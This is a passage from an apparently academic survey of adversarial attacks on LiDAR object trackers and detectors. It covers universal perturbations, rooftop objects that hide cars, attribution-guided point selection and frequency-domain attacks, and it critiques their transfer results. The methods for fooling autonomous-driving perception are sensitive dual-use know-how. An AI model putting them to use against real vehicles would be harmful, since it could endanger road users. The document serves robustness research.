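Unlike TAN and TAPG, a universal attack reuses one perturbation across objects and scenes. This is straightforward for images but awkward for LiDAR, because a point cloud has no fixed order or size. In their attack on single-object trackers, Cheng and colleagues solved this by matching points according to the shape of the tracked object. In *Transferable universal adversarial attack against 3D object detection with latent feature disruption*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) stored the perturbation in small blocks of space and attacked detectors. Neither group tested its attack on multi-object tracking.

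### Pixels have addresses and points do not

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, attacked trackers that follow one object through ordinary video. These trackers receive every search image at the same size, 255 by 255 pixels, so one array $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ of that size fits every frame:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{S}}_t = \mathbf{S}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

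The equivalent for a point cloud would be an array with one row per point. But row 7 may be a headlight on one car and part of a rear tyre on the next. Resampling every template to 512 points, as P2B does, keeps the number of rows constant but leaves their order arbitrary. If a car has only 50 LiDAR points, resampling also repeats each one about ten times, and a fixed array would move each copy in a different direction.

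The order of the points makes no difference to a tracker built on PointNet++, but it makes a large difference to the attack. Suppose the points arrive in random order, so that point $i$ receives row $\pi(i)$ of the perturbation, and let $\mathbf{g}_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to point $i$. For small displacements, the average change in the loss over all possible orders is

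$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}_{\pi(i)}\Big] = \Big(\sum_i \mathbf{g}_i\Big) \cdot \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}},$$

where $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the average row. The right-hand side is the change the attacker would get by shifting the whole cloud by $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$. On average, the differences between the rows contribute nothing. A universal attack that moves points therefore needs a rule for assigning displacements to them.

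The problem nearly disappears in the range view, a LiDAR format that arranges a sweep as an image with one row per laser beam and one column per direction. A fixed array would fit every sweep in this format, just as it fits every photograph. The LiDAR-SHIELD tool, from Gkillas and colleagues, attacks segmentation models that use range views, but none of its listed attacks is universal. The drawback is that each entry in the array would belong to a direction from the sensor rather than to a part of a car. The four single-object trackers described earlier also take points, not range images.

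*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) also uses a grid, but to build a reusable map of where detectors are sensitive rather than a reusable set of displacements. For each object, it takes an attribution map, which scores how much each point matters to a detector, and reduces it to a small 2D matrix. It then adds up the matrices of many objects.

### What image trackers had already shown

It wasn't obvious that universal perturbations would work on trackers. *SPARK*, which describes an attack on image trackers, argues that these perturbations are often ineffective because every video starts with a different target. A single-object tracker has to follow whatever is boxed in the first frame, rather than choose from a fixed list of categories as an image classifier does.

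Early generators made a new perturbation for each search image, which slowed trackers by up to 40 frames per second. In 2020, Nakka and Salzmann trained a generator that used only the template and produced one perturbation for the whole video. Generating it took 8 milliseconds per video, after which the attack only had to add it to each search image. *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2022) then reported that a generator trained this way produced almost the same pattern for any template, so the pattern from an arbitrary template could be reused on any other video. A pattern computed on SiamRPN++ was highly effective on four other trackers (SiamBAN, SiamCAR, DiMP and Ocean).

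Nakka and Salzmann attribute the fixed pattern to the design of the generator, which isn't given the target's surroundings and so can't rely on them. The training loss may also have contributed. In the 2020 version, every untargeted attack was meant to make the tracker select a box of one fixed size at a fixed distance directly below the target's true centre. Search images are roughly centred on the target, so this false target falls on about the same pixels each time. One pattern can therefore work for many videos, but a point cloud has no equivalent fixed location for the false target.

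Other papers from about the same time tried universal attacks on image trackers. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) adds one fixed perturbation to the template and a small fixed patch to the search image, which makes the tracker SiamFC++ follow the patch along a path the attacker chooses. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking* uses only a patch, trained to make the network's representations of texture differ between the template and the search image. All of these attacks target single-object tracking with 2D boxes.

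### Matching points by the shape of the template

*Universal Adversarial Attack Against 3D Object Tracking* (Cheng, Sang and colleagues, 2021) applied universal perturbations to 3D object tracking. In December 2023, Cheng and colleagues published a topology-aware attack that perturbs the template of a single-object tracker.

The attack first computes an "atomic" perturbation, which is designed to make the tracker fail on one particular template. The loss for this step has three parts. The confidence loss deals with how sure the tracker is of its prediction. In a tracker like P2B, which outputs its highest-scoring candidate box, lowering the score of the right candidate isn't enough on its own, because the runner-up may be only a few centimetres away. The distance and direction losses deal with where the prediction goes. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the vector from the target's true centre to the predicted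 one, a natural way to separate the two is

$$\mathbf{e} = \|\mathbf{e}\| \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|},$$

with the distance loss acting on the length and the direction loss on the unit vector.

An error in any direction can lower Success and Precision. But direction may matter when the attack combines perturbations from different templates, because one that pushes the box left and another that pushes it right could cancel out.

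The next step adds the atomic perturbations together, one template after another. In outline, and with the kind of size limit that is usual in universal attacks on images, the update is

$$\mathbf{v} \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{M}_k \boldsymbol{\delta}_k\big).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}_k$ is the atomic perturbation for template $k$, and $\mathbf{M}_k$ rearranges its rows so that matching points on different templates share a row of $\mathbf{v}$. Without this rearrangement, similar perturbations could cancel when added. For example, the best attack on each of two similar cars might move the front points 5 centimetres forward and the rear points 5 centimetres backward. If one array lists the front points first and the other lists the rear points first, adding them row by row gives zero everywhere. If the rows match, each point moves 10 centimetres, which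 a 5-centimetre limit would cut back to the original attack.

Cheng and colleagues get the matching from the template's topology (how its points fit together as a shape), both when building the perturbation and when applying it to a new template. The displacements are fixed, but the input determines which point receives each one. The attack is therefore somewhere between a fixed image pattern and TAN's generator.

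Shape is a limited guide for matching points between objects because LiDAR templates are incomplete. If one template shows the rear left corner of a car and another shows the front right corner of a different car, their points have few true counterparts. Displacements must also rotate with the object. Otherwise, a displacement that moves points forward on one car would move them sideways on a car at right angles to it.

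Cheng and colleagues found that the universal perturbation significantly degraded tracking on KITTI. The attack by Yao and colleagues is a useful comparison because it uses the geometry of each input, which gives it an advantage over a universal one. With full access to P2B, it cut the tracker's Success from 53.3 to 29.6 on KITTI (a 44% drop) and from 39.0 to 27.6 on nuScenes (29%). A universal attack that came close to these figures on unseen templates would be strong, and even a much weaker one could still matter because it needs no new gradients at attack time.

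The cleanest test of the matching rule would be to shuffle the finished perturbation's displacements among the points of the same template and rerun the tracker. Shuffling doesn't change the displacements themselves, so any difference in Success must come from which points receive them. If Success barely changed, the topology would be adding little, and a simpler attack would be enough.

Working across templates doesn't guarantee working across trackers, and M2Track has no template to perturb.

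### Storing the perturbation in space

Cai and colleagues avoid matching objects altogether. They encode the perturbation in voxel units, where a voxel is a small box-shaped cell of space. The basic idea is that each cell holds a displacement, and a point receives the displacement of the cell it falls in:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}} = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{v}\big[\lfloor \mathbf{p}/s \rfloor\big],$$

where $s$ is the width of a cell and the brackets round each coordinate down to a cell number. The order of the points no longer matters and neither does their number, because a cell with no points simply goes unused.

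A single table for the whole scene would be large, however. With half-metre cells, an area 80 metres square and 4 metres high has 204,800 cells, more than the number of points in a typical KITTI frame. Most cells would be empty in any given frame, so an attacker would need many scenes to learn a useful displacement for each. The table would also fit only scenes of that size. The perturbation units of Cai and colleagues adapt to LiDAR scenes of different scales. One way to do this is to repeat a small block across the scene. A block 10 metres square and 4 metres high has only 3,200 cells, and 64 copies cover the same area. The attacker can then learn each cell's displacement from points all over the scene.

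The same encoding lets the attack work on detectors with different input formats. Some detectors process the raw points, while others first sort them into voxels or into vertical columns called pillars. The attack changes the points' coordinates before this step, so every detector can take the altered cloud as input, but the effect can vary between detectors. For example, a detector might record only whether each 10-centimetre voxel contains a point. If an attack moves points 3 centimetres along one axis, about 30% of them cross into another voxel, and the rest leave the input unchanged. A point that crosses also has no effect if its old voxel still contains another point and its new voxel already contained one.

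Cai and colleagues train the perturbation to suppress the detector's output, so that it finds fewer objects, and to disrupt its latent features, the intermediate values it computes. They push the outputs of the shallow layers, those closest to the input, away from their normal values. They also use a layer activation loss to weaken the most significant features in the backbone, the network's main feature extractor.

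Attacks on shallow layers are meant to transfer better because early layers respond to local structure that any detector needs, while the final layers are specific to how a detector proposes boxes. TAN used a similar idea but disturbed the features of P2B's best candidate, much nearer the output. The argument is less convincing when one network takes raw points as input and another takes pillars, because their first layers do quite different things.

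Cai and colleagues found that their attack outperformed earlier ones across several popular detectors and large datasets. But *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a universal noise pattern did not easily fool detectors on nuScenes and Waymo. The two results are compatible because the noise came from black-box attacks, which had no access to the detectors' internal features. Together they suggest that universal perturbations for detectors must be designed with some care.

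The same study also bears on Tian and colleagues' proposal that sparse data makes single-object trackers more robust. It found that Waymo's dense 64-beam clouds gave no protection against moved points, and argues that a denser cloud gives an attacker more geometry to manipulate. Removing points did more harm on the sparser nuScenes data. If these results carry over to trackers, denser data would make them more vulnerable to moved points but less vulnerable to removed ones, and a study that only moves points would make sparse data look safer than it is.

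*ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness* presents a superficially similar attack that works inside the detector. It trains a network that takes a scene's voxel features as input and outputs changes to them. Those changes depend on the scene, so the attack, like TAN, is not universal. The altered features may also not correspond to any point cloud, whereas the voxel units always yield one.

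### A fixed object on the roof

The clearest figures on how a universal LiDAR attack transfers come from an older study of detectors. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) optimised the shape of a single object that hides a car when placed on its roof. They simulated where the laser beams would hit the object and added those points to KITTI frames. The perturbation is a surface fixed relative to the car, and the laser determines how many points the surface returns, so no matching is necessary.

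A detector may propose many overlapping boxes for one car, and removing only the best of them would leave the others. The attack therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{(y,\,s)} \mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\, \log(1 - s),$$

where the sum covers every proposed box $y$ with a confidence $s$ and an overlap with the true box $y^*$ that both exceed 0.1. The loss is lowest when all these confidences are near zero, and the boxes that fit the car best count most. Tu and colleagues trained on all the cars in their training set together, 6,864 in total, and tested on 6,544 others.

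The table shows how often each object hid a car that the detector had found without it. Each row is one object, named after the detector used to optimise it.

| Object optimised on | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on PointRCNN | Tested on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

PIXOR takes voxels as input, PointRCNN takes raw points and PointPillars takes pillars. The PIXOR object is the most effective on its own detector but transfers worst, averaging 14% on the other two detectors compared with 42% for the PointPillars object. An attacker who chose the detector that was easiest to fool as a surrogate would therefore have chosen the worst of the three.

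An adversarial object can lose effectiveness even when transferred between two models with the same architecture. When Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice with different random seeds, the object optimised on the first copy hid 77.3% of cars from that copy but only 53.9% from the second. The object optimised on the second copy worked about equally well on both (72.1% and 73.5%). A 20-point drop between two different detectors may therefore have little to do with their architectures.

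To isolate the effect of the input format, Tu and colleagues also built a version of PIXOR that used pillars instead of voxels and left the rest of the network unchanged. This version was much more robust. They think that processing the individual points before flattening the cloud into a bird's-eye view makes a detector harder to fool with rooftop objects. The result suggests that a perturbation may not affect all detectors similarly, even if they can all accept it as input.

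PointRCNN probably resisted attacks for a different reason. It proposes a box from every point, and a nearby car returns so many points that suppressing all the proposals is very hard. Attacks on it almost never succeeded close to the sensor but succeeded much more often further away. An average success rate over a whole dataset can hide this kind of variation, which matters because a vehicle most urgently needs to detect nearby cars.

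Unlike many later studies, this one has good controls. An unmodified sphere, the starting shape for the optimisation, had little effect on detection. Ordinary objects had a larger effect. A simulated couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from the PIXOR detector before optimisation and 68.6% after changes of at most 3 centimetres to its surface. About a third of the final effect therefore came from the presence of the couch alone. The detector had presumably seldom seen a couch on a car roof in training.

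Tu and colleagues defended PIXOR by retraining it with random shapes on car roofs. A new object optimised against the retrained detector succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the attack on the original detector, and ordinary detection improved slightly. Training on adversarial shapes lowered the rate to 10.8%. A universal perturbation of this kind may be easier to defend against than one that changes with every frame, because the detector only has to learn to ignore one kind of anomaly.

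Later work has extended the idea of a reusable object. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) optimised one object against a detector that combines camera images with LiDAR. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu, 2025) adjusted an object to work in any scene using only a 3D scene model's final labels, without gradients or confidence scores.

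### None of these results is about tracks

The attacks by Cheng and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues have not been evaluated on multi-object tracking. The topology-aware attack perturbs a template, which systems like AB3DMOT don't have, so it would need a redesign to run on them. The voxel attack could run on AB3DMOT's detector without a redesign, but its published results cover only the boxes that detectors output, before association links them into tracks.

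The rooftop results have the same limit, and their success rate is a poor guide to what a tracker would lose. Tu and colleagues counted a car as hidden whenever no box overlapped it by more than 0.7 in the bird's-eye view. For a car 4 metres long, a box 75 centimetres too far forward has an overlap of 0.68 and counts as a successful attack, but AB3DMOT's loose matching rule could still link that box to the right track. The study also treated each car in each frame as a separate sample. A success rate of 77% could therefore mean that about three-quarters of the cars are missed in every frame, or that every car is missed in some frames and detected in others. These two cases would affect identity numbers very differently.

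The voxel attack ties each displacement to a cell fixed relative to the sensor, so the displacements applied to a moving car can change from frame to frame. At 50 km/h relative to the sensor, a car covers 1.4 metres between KITTI frames, nearly three half-metre cells, and the points on its bumper could shift left in one frame and up in the next. A parked car in front of a stationary sensor would receive the same displacements in every frame. A perturbation optimised on single frames ignores this difference, even though a tracker's motion estimate depends on it.

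*Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025) tests a LiDAR perturbation against a system with tracking and association, in which several vehicles share their detections. But the attack iteratively computes a separate perturbation for each vehicle at each moment, so it isn't universal. A direct test would apply one fixed voxel perturbation to every frame of the nuScenes validation scenes, run a complete tracker on the resulting boxes, and report identity switches alongside AMOTA. The control would be random displacements of the same size, stored in the same cells.

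## Attacks that first find which points matter to the tracker

A tracker relies on some of the points in its search area much more than on others. TAPG guesses which ones by starting from the points inside the target's box. *Black-box Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attack For 3D Object Tracking* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures each point's importance by deleting random groups of points and observing how the tracker's output changes. It then perturbs only the important points. Other attacks rank points by the shape of the surface around them, or rank the smooth and jagged components of the whole cloud. All the tracking results below concern single-object LiDAR trackers.

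The idea comes from work on classifiers, where a few points can determine the output. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) fooled popular classifiers almost every time by moving a single well-chosen point.

### Importance from deleted points

The attack ranks points by occlusion, hiding parts of the input and observing how the model's output changes. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel et al., 2022) had already used occlusion to explain LiDAR detectors. For a tracker, the procedure is as follows.

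1. Draw a random subset of the search area's points.
2. Run the tracker on the subset and score its box, for example by overlap with the true box.
3. Repeat many times with new subsets.
4. Give each point the average score of the subsets that contained it.

These averages make up the attribution map. With $\omega_j^i = 1$ if sample $i$ contains point $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $S^i$ as the score of sample $i$,

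$$\psi_j \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} S^i\, \omega_j^i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_j^i}.$$

In a toy example, a car has four points: two neighbouring ones on the rear bumper (R1 and R2), one on the front bumper (F) and one on a door (D). The tracker needs points from both ends of the car to place its box well. The overlap is 0.9 if it receives F and at least one rear point, 0.5 if it receives points from only one end, and 0.1 if it receives none from either end. Eight random subsets of the points might look like this.

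| Sample | Points kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1, F | 0.9 |
| 2 | R2, D | 0.5 |
| 3 | F, D | 0.5 |
| 4 | R1, R2, F | 0.9 |
| 5 | D | 0.1 |
| 6 | R1, D | 0.5 |
| 7 | R2, F, D | 0.9 |
| 8 | R1, R2 | 0.5 |

F appears in samples 1, 3, 4 and 7, so its score is $(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.8$. Both rear points score 0.7 and the door point scores 0.5. A point with no influence should score roughly 0.6, the average over all eight samples. The door point has no influence, and over all 16 possible subsets it would score exactly 0.6. Its 0.5 is sampling error from using only eight samples, but one could easily conclude from it that the door harms tracking.

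Deleting one point at a time would take only four runs, but it would not reveal that the rear bumper matters. If either R1 or R2 is deleted, the other still marks the end of the car and the overlap stays at 0.9. LiDAR points often have neighbours that carry nearly the same information, so the method has to delete many points at once.

### Which points to delete, and in what groups

Real search areas have far too many subsets of points for point-by-point sampling. OccAM divides space into 20-centimetre cubes and keeps or deletes all the points in a cube together. It rotates and shifts the grid at random for each sample, so the same neighbouring points are not always grouped together.

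The size of the groups affects the ranking. If the toy grid puts R1 and R2 in one cube, the average overlap becomes 0.5, and the front and rear points all score 0.7. Both ends are then 0.2 above the average, whereas the rear points were only 0.1 above it when deleted separately. Large groups show that the rear end matters as a whole, and small groups show which points in a region matter most, so Cheng and colleagues combine several scales. A simple average of the two toy maps would put the front point 0.2 above the average overlap and each rear point 0.15 above it.

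The samples also reveal little if the method keeps too few or too many points. If the toy method keeps each point with 10% probability, the tracker receives no points from either end in 73% of samples. If it keeps each point with 90% probability, the tracker receives points from both ends in 89% of samples. In both cases, most samples produce the same overlap. OccAM adjusts the share it keeps by distance. A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away, so OccAM deletes a larger share of the nearby cubes.

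Cheng and colleagues instead give points inside bounding boxes a higher probability of being sampled, because these points probably contribute more to the prediction. The target then stays recognisable in enough samples for the scores to vary. The formula above still works with unequal probabilities, since it divides each point's total by the number of samples containing that point.

This saves runs only if the important points are inside the box, and for detectors they aren't always. Schinagl and colleagues deleted every point inside the detected boxes and found that neither the overlap nor the confidence fell to zero. PointPillars sometimes still detected an object in an empty box because of the gap the object had left in the surrounding ground points. In *Contextual Attribution Maps-Guided Transferable Adversarial Attack for 3D Object Detection* (2024), Cai, Wang and colleagues perturbed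 only the area around the object, guided by an attribution map of that area. The attack succeeded in more than 68% of attempts on three datasets, including 83% on KITTI, and in at least 50% when transferred to each of four detectors. They conclude that all four detectors depend too much on context.

Favouring points in the box seems safe for M2Track, which discards most of the background. This is less clear for P2B, because points anywhere in its search area can vote for the target's centre. A strong preference for points in the box would leave the background with fewer samples and noisier scores, which could hide an unexpected dependence on background points.

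### Moving the selected points along the surface

Having selected the critical points, Cheng and colleagues impose a hard geometric constraint on how they may move, so that the perturbation leaves the object's surface unchanged. A natural way to do this is to remove the part of each displacement that points out of the surface. If $\mathbf{n}_j$ is the unit normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at point $j$, then

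$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_j' = \boldsymbol{\delta}_j - (\boldsymbol{\delta}_j \cdot \mathbf{n}_j)\,\mathbf{n}_j .$$

On a flat door, the points then slide sideways and stay on the surface. On a curved panel, they leave it slightly. A 5-centimetre slide on a panel with a 50-centimetre radius puts a point about 2.5 millimetres off the surface. Preserving the surface does not make the cloud physically possible, because the spacing of the points still changes and the points leave their laser beams.

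In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers and allowed movement only along the surface normal, the component that the formula removes. Movement along the normal changes the shape directly, so it may do more damage per centimetre, but it leaves visible bumps.

Cheng and colleagues' attack uses losses on both the tracker's predicted motion and its spatial output. If the tracker's new centre is $\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{m}_t$ and the clean and perturbed runs start from the same previous box, then the error in the motion $\mathbf{m}_t$ equals the error in the centre. A motion loss therefore adds something only if it treats speed and direction differently or covers several frames. For a car that moves 1.4 metres between frames, a 70-centimetre error backwards halves its apparent speed,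 while the same error sideways turns its apparent course by about 27 degrees. Both errors lower Precision by the same amount, but they give a motion planner very different predictions.

The map is an imperfect guide for the attack because occlusion measures the effect of removing points, while the attack moves them. In the toy example, the door point scores zero because the tracker locates the car by its two ends. If an attacker moved that point half a metre beyond the front bumper, the tracker might treat it as the new front end. The map can therefore give a low score to a point that would be harmful if moved. The surface constraint reduces this mismatch, since points that stay on the surface can't easily create a false end, but it does not remove it.

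### How much of the attack is black-box?

The attribution step is strictly black-box because it needs only the tracker's boxes for many altered inputs, not its weights or architecture. But it can be slow. OccAM uses 3,000 runs per point cloud, which took about 50 seconds with PointPillars on one graphics card, while KITTI records ten clouds a second. A single-object tracker processes a much smaller area, and favouring the box should reduce the number of runs, but the search area changes in every frame, so the attribution map must change too.

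The perturbation step minimises several losses, which normally requires gradients. If the gradients come from the victim tracker, this half of the attack is white-box, whatever access the first half needs. If they come from a surrogate, the method is a transfer attack preceded by a query stage. Estimating them from outputs alone would keep the whole attack black-box but require many more runs. The "black-box" in the paper's title may well describe only the explanation method, so it should not count as evidence that the attack works without access to the victim's internals.

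Cheng and colleagues found that tiny perturbations of the critical points pushed the predictions of 3D trackers well away from the true boxes on public benchmarks. They argue that earlier attacks perturbed points indiscriminately, which required more computation and gave a poor trade-off between strength and visibility. Testing whether the map accounts for the improvement would require comparing critical points with the same number of randomly chosen points inside the box, under the same losses and surface constraint.

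### Curvature and entropy

Yao and colleagues choose their critical points without querying the tracker. They select points by curvature and entropy, which depend only on the geometry of the cloud, and move them along the normal. A common way to compute both measures is to take a point's nearest neighbours and measure their spread in three perpendicular directions. If $p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3$ are the shares of the total spread in these directions, $p_1$ serves as the curvature and $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ as the entropy.

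For a patch of a flat door with evenly spread points, the shares are 0, ½ and ½, so the curvature is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. Where points spread equally in all directions, as they might around a wing mirror, the curvature is ⅓ and the entropy is 1.10. The ranking therefore places corners and complicated parts higher. It needs no tracker runs and is the same for every victim tracker, which is an advantage if trackers tend to use the same geometry.

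OccAM's maps partly support this choice. For the three detectors that Schinagl and colleagues compared (PointPillars, SECOND and PV-RCNN), the roof was important for recognising a car, while the doors mattered little. But PointPillars also relied on licence plates, which stand out because they reflect the laser strongly. Plates are flat, so they would rank low by curvature. When Schinagl and colleagues retrained PointPillars without reflectivity, it relied more on the edges of the car. Geometry is therefore a better guide to which points matter when a model receives only coordinates.

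The second part of the attack by Yao and colleagues slightly rotates the whole cloud. It chooses the rotation by Thompson sampling, which keeps an estimate of how well each option works, draws a random value from each estimate, and tries the option with the highest draw. It still tries options whose estimates are uncertain, so the search does not settle too soon. Points farther from the axis move more, and a rotation of 2 degrees moves a point 4 metres away by 14 centimetres.

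Because the attack combines rotation with point selection, the results can't show how much the curvature ranking contributes. The largest drops in BAT's Success were 47.0% on KITTI and 22.5% on nuScenes. If these are drop rates, the KITTI figure exceeds the 44% that the white-box attack achieved on P2B. But both figures are maximums, so they are poor estimates of what an attacker would typically achieve.

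### Frequency bands

The third ranking, in *Frequency-Domain Importance-Based Attack for 3D Point Cloud Object Tracking* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is of shape components rather than individual points. The attack splits the search area's shape into components that range from smooth to jagged, finds the smooth ones that P2B relies on most, and perturbs them.

To do this, they link each point to its nearest neighbours and record the strength of the links in a matrix $\mathbf{W}$. With $\mathbf{D}$ as the diagonal matrix of each point's total link strength, they compute

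$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{W} = \mathbf{V}\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{V}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{V}\hat{\mathbf{x}} .$$

The columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are patterns over the points. Values change gradually between neighbouring points in low-frequency patterns and abruptly in high-frequency ones. Each row of $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how much of one pattern the coordinates $\mathbf{x}$ contain. An attacker can change these coefficients and convert them back into points.

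Ma and colleagues expected smooth components to transfer better, because different networks learn similar broad shapes while fine detail is closer to noise. When they kept only the lowest third of the frequencies, with no attack, P2B's Success on KITTI cars fell from 53.3 to 46.0, a 14% drop that they call marginal. With only the lowest fifth, Success was 39.6. P2B therefore gets most of its information from the broad shape, but a fair amount from finer detail.

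Ma and colleagues also measure importance by occlusion, but they apply it to frequencies. For each group of four neighbouring coefficients in the lowest third of the frequencies, they set the group to zero, convert the rest back into a point cloud, run the tracker and record how much the overlap falls. Groups that matter more get larger weights, so the same learned perturbation changes them more. The optimiser then adjusts the perturbation so that P2B ranks poor candidate boxes above better ones. A limit on the Chamfer distance keeps the perturbed points roughly 7 centimetres from the original cloud.

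The group containing the lowest pattern is suspect. If the neighbour links connect the whole cloud, this pattern has the same value at every point, so changing its coefficient shifts the entire search area, including the target. A tracker that follows such a shift is working properly, as with the rebuilt TAN.

The weights contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Without weighting, the attack lowered P2B's Success on KITTI to 32.5. (The paper lists this setting as a maximum weight of zero, which taken literally would cancel the perturbation.) Success fell to 31.6 with weights of up to 1 and to 28.9 with weights of up to 1.5, so 20.8 of the 24.4 points lost did not depend on the importance ranking. Raising the maximum from 1 to 1.5 also enlarges the perturbation of the important components, which may explain most of the remaining drop. The ranking looks more useful on nuScenes, where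 Success was 39.0 before the attack, 32.8 without weighting and 27.3 with the largest weights.

### Two rankings, nearly the same damage

The papers on the geometric and frequency attacks report identical clean scores for P2B on both datasets, so the two groups probably attacked the same trained tracker. White-box Success on KITTI fell to 29.6 under the geometric attack and 28.9 under the frequency attack. On nuScenes it fell to 27.6 and 27.3, respectively. The results are within a point of each other on each dataset, although one attack ranks points by local shape and the other ranks frequency bands by tracker output. Both attacks use a loss that pushes candidate boxes away from the target. That loss accounted for 5.1 points of Success on KITTI in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the choice of loss may matter more than how the attacker ranks the input.

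Ma and colleagues also tested transfer in every direction between P2B, BAT and MixCycle, with M2Track as an additional victim model. MixCycle here is a semi-supervised version of P2B trained on a 10% sample of the data. The table shows Success on cars, with white-box results in italics.

| Victim | Clean | Random noise | From P2B | From BAT | From MixCycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2B, KITTI | 53.3 | 48.9 | *28.9* | 39.8 | 37.5 |
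| BAT, KITTI | 65.3 | 55.2 | 48.7 | *29.5* | 46.2 |
| MixCycle, KITTI | 45.1 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 37.1 | *28.2* |
| M2Track, KITTI | 67.4 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| P2B, nuScenes | 39.0 | 37.0 | *27.3* | 33.7 | 28.5 |
| BAT, nuScenes | 40.3 | 39.6 | 31.0 | *25.1* | 30.5 |
| MixCycle, nuScenes | 34.2 | 33.1 | 28.6 | 29.0 | *22.3* |
| M2Track, nuScenes | 57.2 | 54.2 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 45.5 |

The noise column changes the picture considerably. M2Track lost 16.5 points on KITTI to perturbations computed on P2B, which looks like good transfer, but it lost 13.6 points to noise alone. The three surrogates added only 2.3 to 3.5 points beyond noise. Among P2B and its two relatives, transfer added between 5.6 and 11.4 points. On KITTI, then, most of the real transfer stayed within one family of trackers. (Ma and colleagues call the noise "heavy". If it was larger than the attack, these differences understate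 the transfer.)

On nuScenes, by contrast, perturbations from MixCycle lowered M2Track's score by 8.7 points more than noise did, about the same margin as for P2B and BAT. MixCycle was the strongest surrogate in nearly every comparison on both datasets, even though it had the lowest clean scores.

These results also complicate the earlier discussion of why attacks are weaker on nuScenes. Perturbations generated on P2B cut BAT's Success by 25% on KITTI and 23% on nuScenes, so the frequency attack is almost as effective on both datasets, unlike the geometric attack. Assuming both studies used the same BAT tracker, the two attacks left it with almost the same score on nuScenes, about 31, and the geometric attack was much stronger only on KITTI. It may work better there because KITTI's point clouds are denser, and curvature is hard to estimate from a handful of points.

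The noise results suggest the opposite. Noise lowered BAT's Success by 15% on KITTI but by less than 2% on nuScenes, and M2Track's by 20% on KITTI and 5% on nuScenes. In the six-attack comparison that introduced TAPG, which used much smaller noise, these trackers' performance fell about equally on both datasets. If the heavy noise was the same size on both datasets, the results support the idea that trackers trained on sparse data tolerate displaced points better, at least when the displacements are large.

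### Removing points and moving them

Attacks can also combine occlusion and displacement. The joint attack by Cheng and colleagues alters the template to imitate two defects of real LiDAR data, missing points and misplaced ones.

The attack works on cubes of space rather than single points. A filter first keeps or removes each cube according to the local density of points. The attack then displaces each remaining cube in a direction restricted by the local geometry. Density is a much simpler measure of importance than an attribution map, since it measures only where the template's points are dense or sparse, regardless of whether the tracker uses them.

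Cheng and colleagues report a 30.5% improvement over existing attacks. If that refers to the joint attack's average drop of 30.2% in Success, the earlier attacks caused a drop of about 23%. Deletion and displacement plausibly reinforce each other. In the toy example, deleting R1 has no effect while R2 is present, but it leaves R2 as the only evidence of the rear end, so moving R2 then does more harm. But averaging over trackers and over the two operations hides where the damage comes from, and displacement may add little when the filter removes many points.

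### Does importance on one tracker hold for another?

An importance map from a surrogate tracker helps an attack on a victim tracker only if both trackers depend on similar points. The most direct test is to compute importance maps for several trackers on the same frames and compare them.

Two studies have built tools for finding which points matter to a tracker. *Superpoints Guided Local Explanation For Deep 3D Trackers* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups nearby points with similar geometry into "superpoints", deletes some of these groups, and trains a simple model to predict how the tracker responds. The paper calls this a surrogate model, but it only approximates one tracker's decision on one search area in a form that people can read. Unlike a surrogate tracker, it cannot track objects.

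The toy car shows why superpoints help. Let $r$, $f$ and $d$ equal 1 if the rear bumper, front bumper and door are present and 0 if not. Then the overlap is exactly

$$0.1 + 0.4\,r + 0.4\,f + 0\,d,$$

and the weights are the explanation. With R1 and R2 as separate inputs, no such sum fits, because the second rear point adds nothing once the first is there. Grouping points that do the same job makes a simple explanation accurate. It also produces larger regions, so the explanation can't tell an attacker which point within a bumper to move.

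Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Surrogate Model-based Explainability Method for 3D Object Tracking*. They extract hidden features of the search area, use likely importance to decide which superpoints to delete, and give more weight to the samples that best represent the tracker's decision. The method produced explanations for several trackers on three large datasets, so one procedure can explain different trackers. However, the explanations may not agree, and both studies focus on explaining each tracker rather than applying the importance found for one tracker to another.

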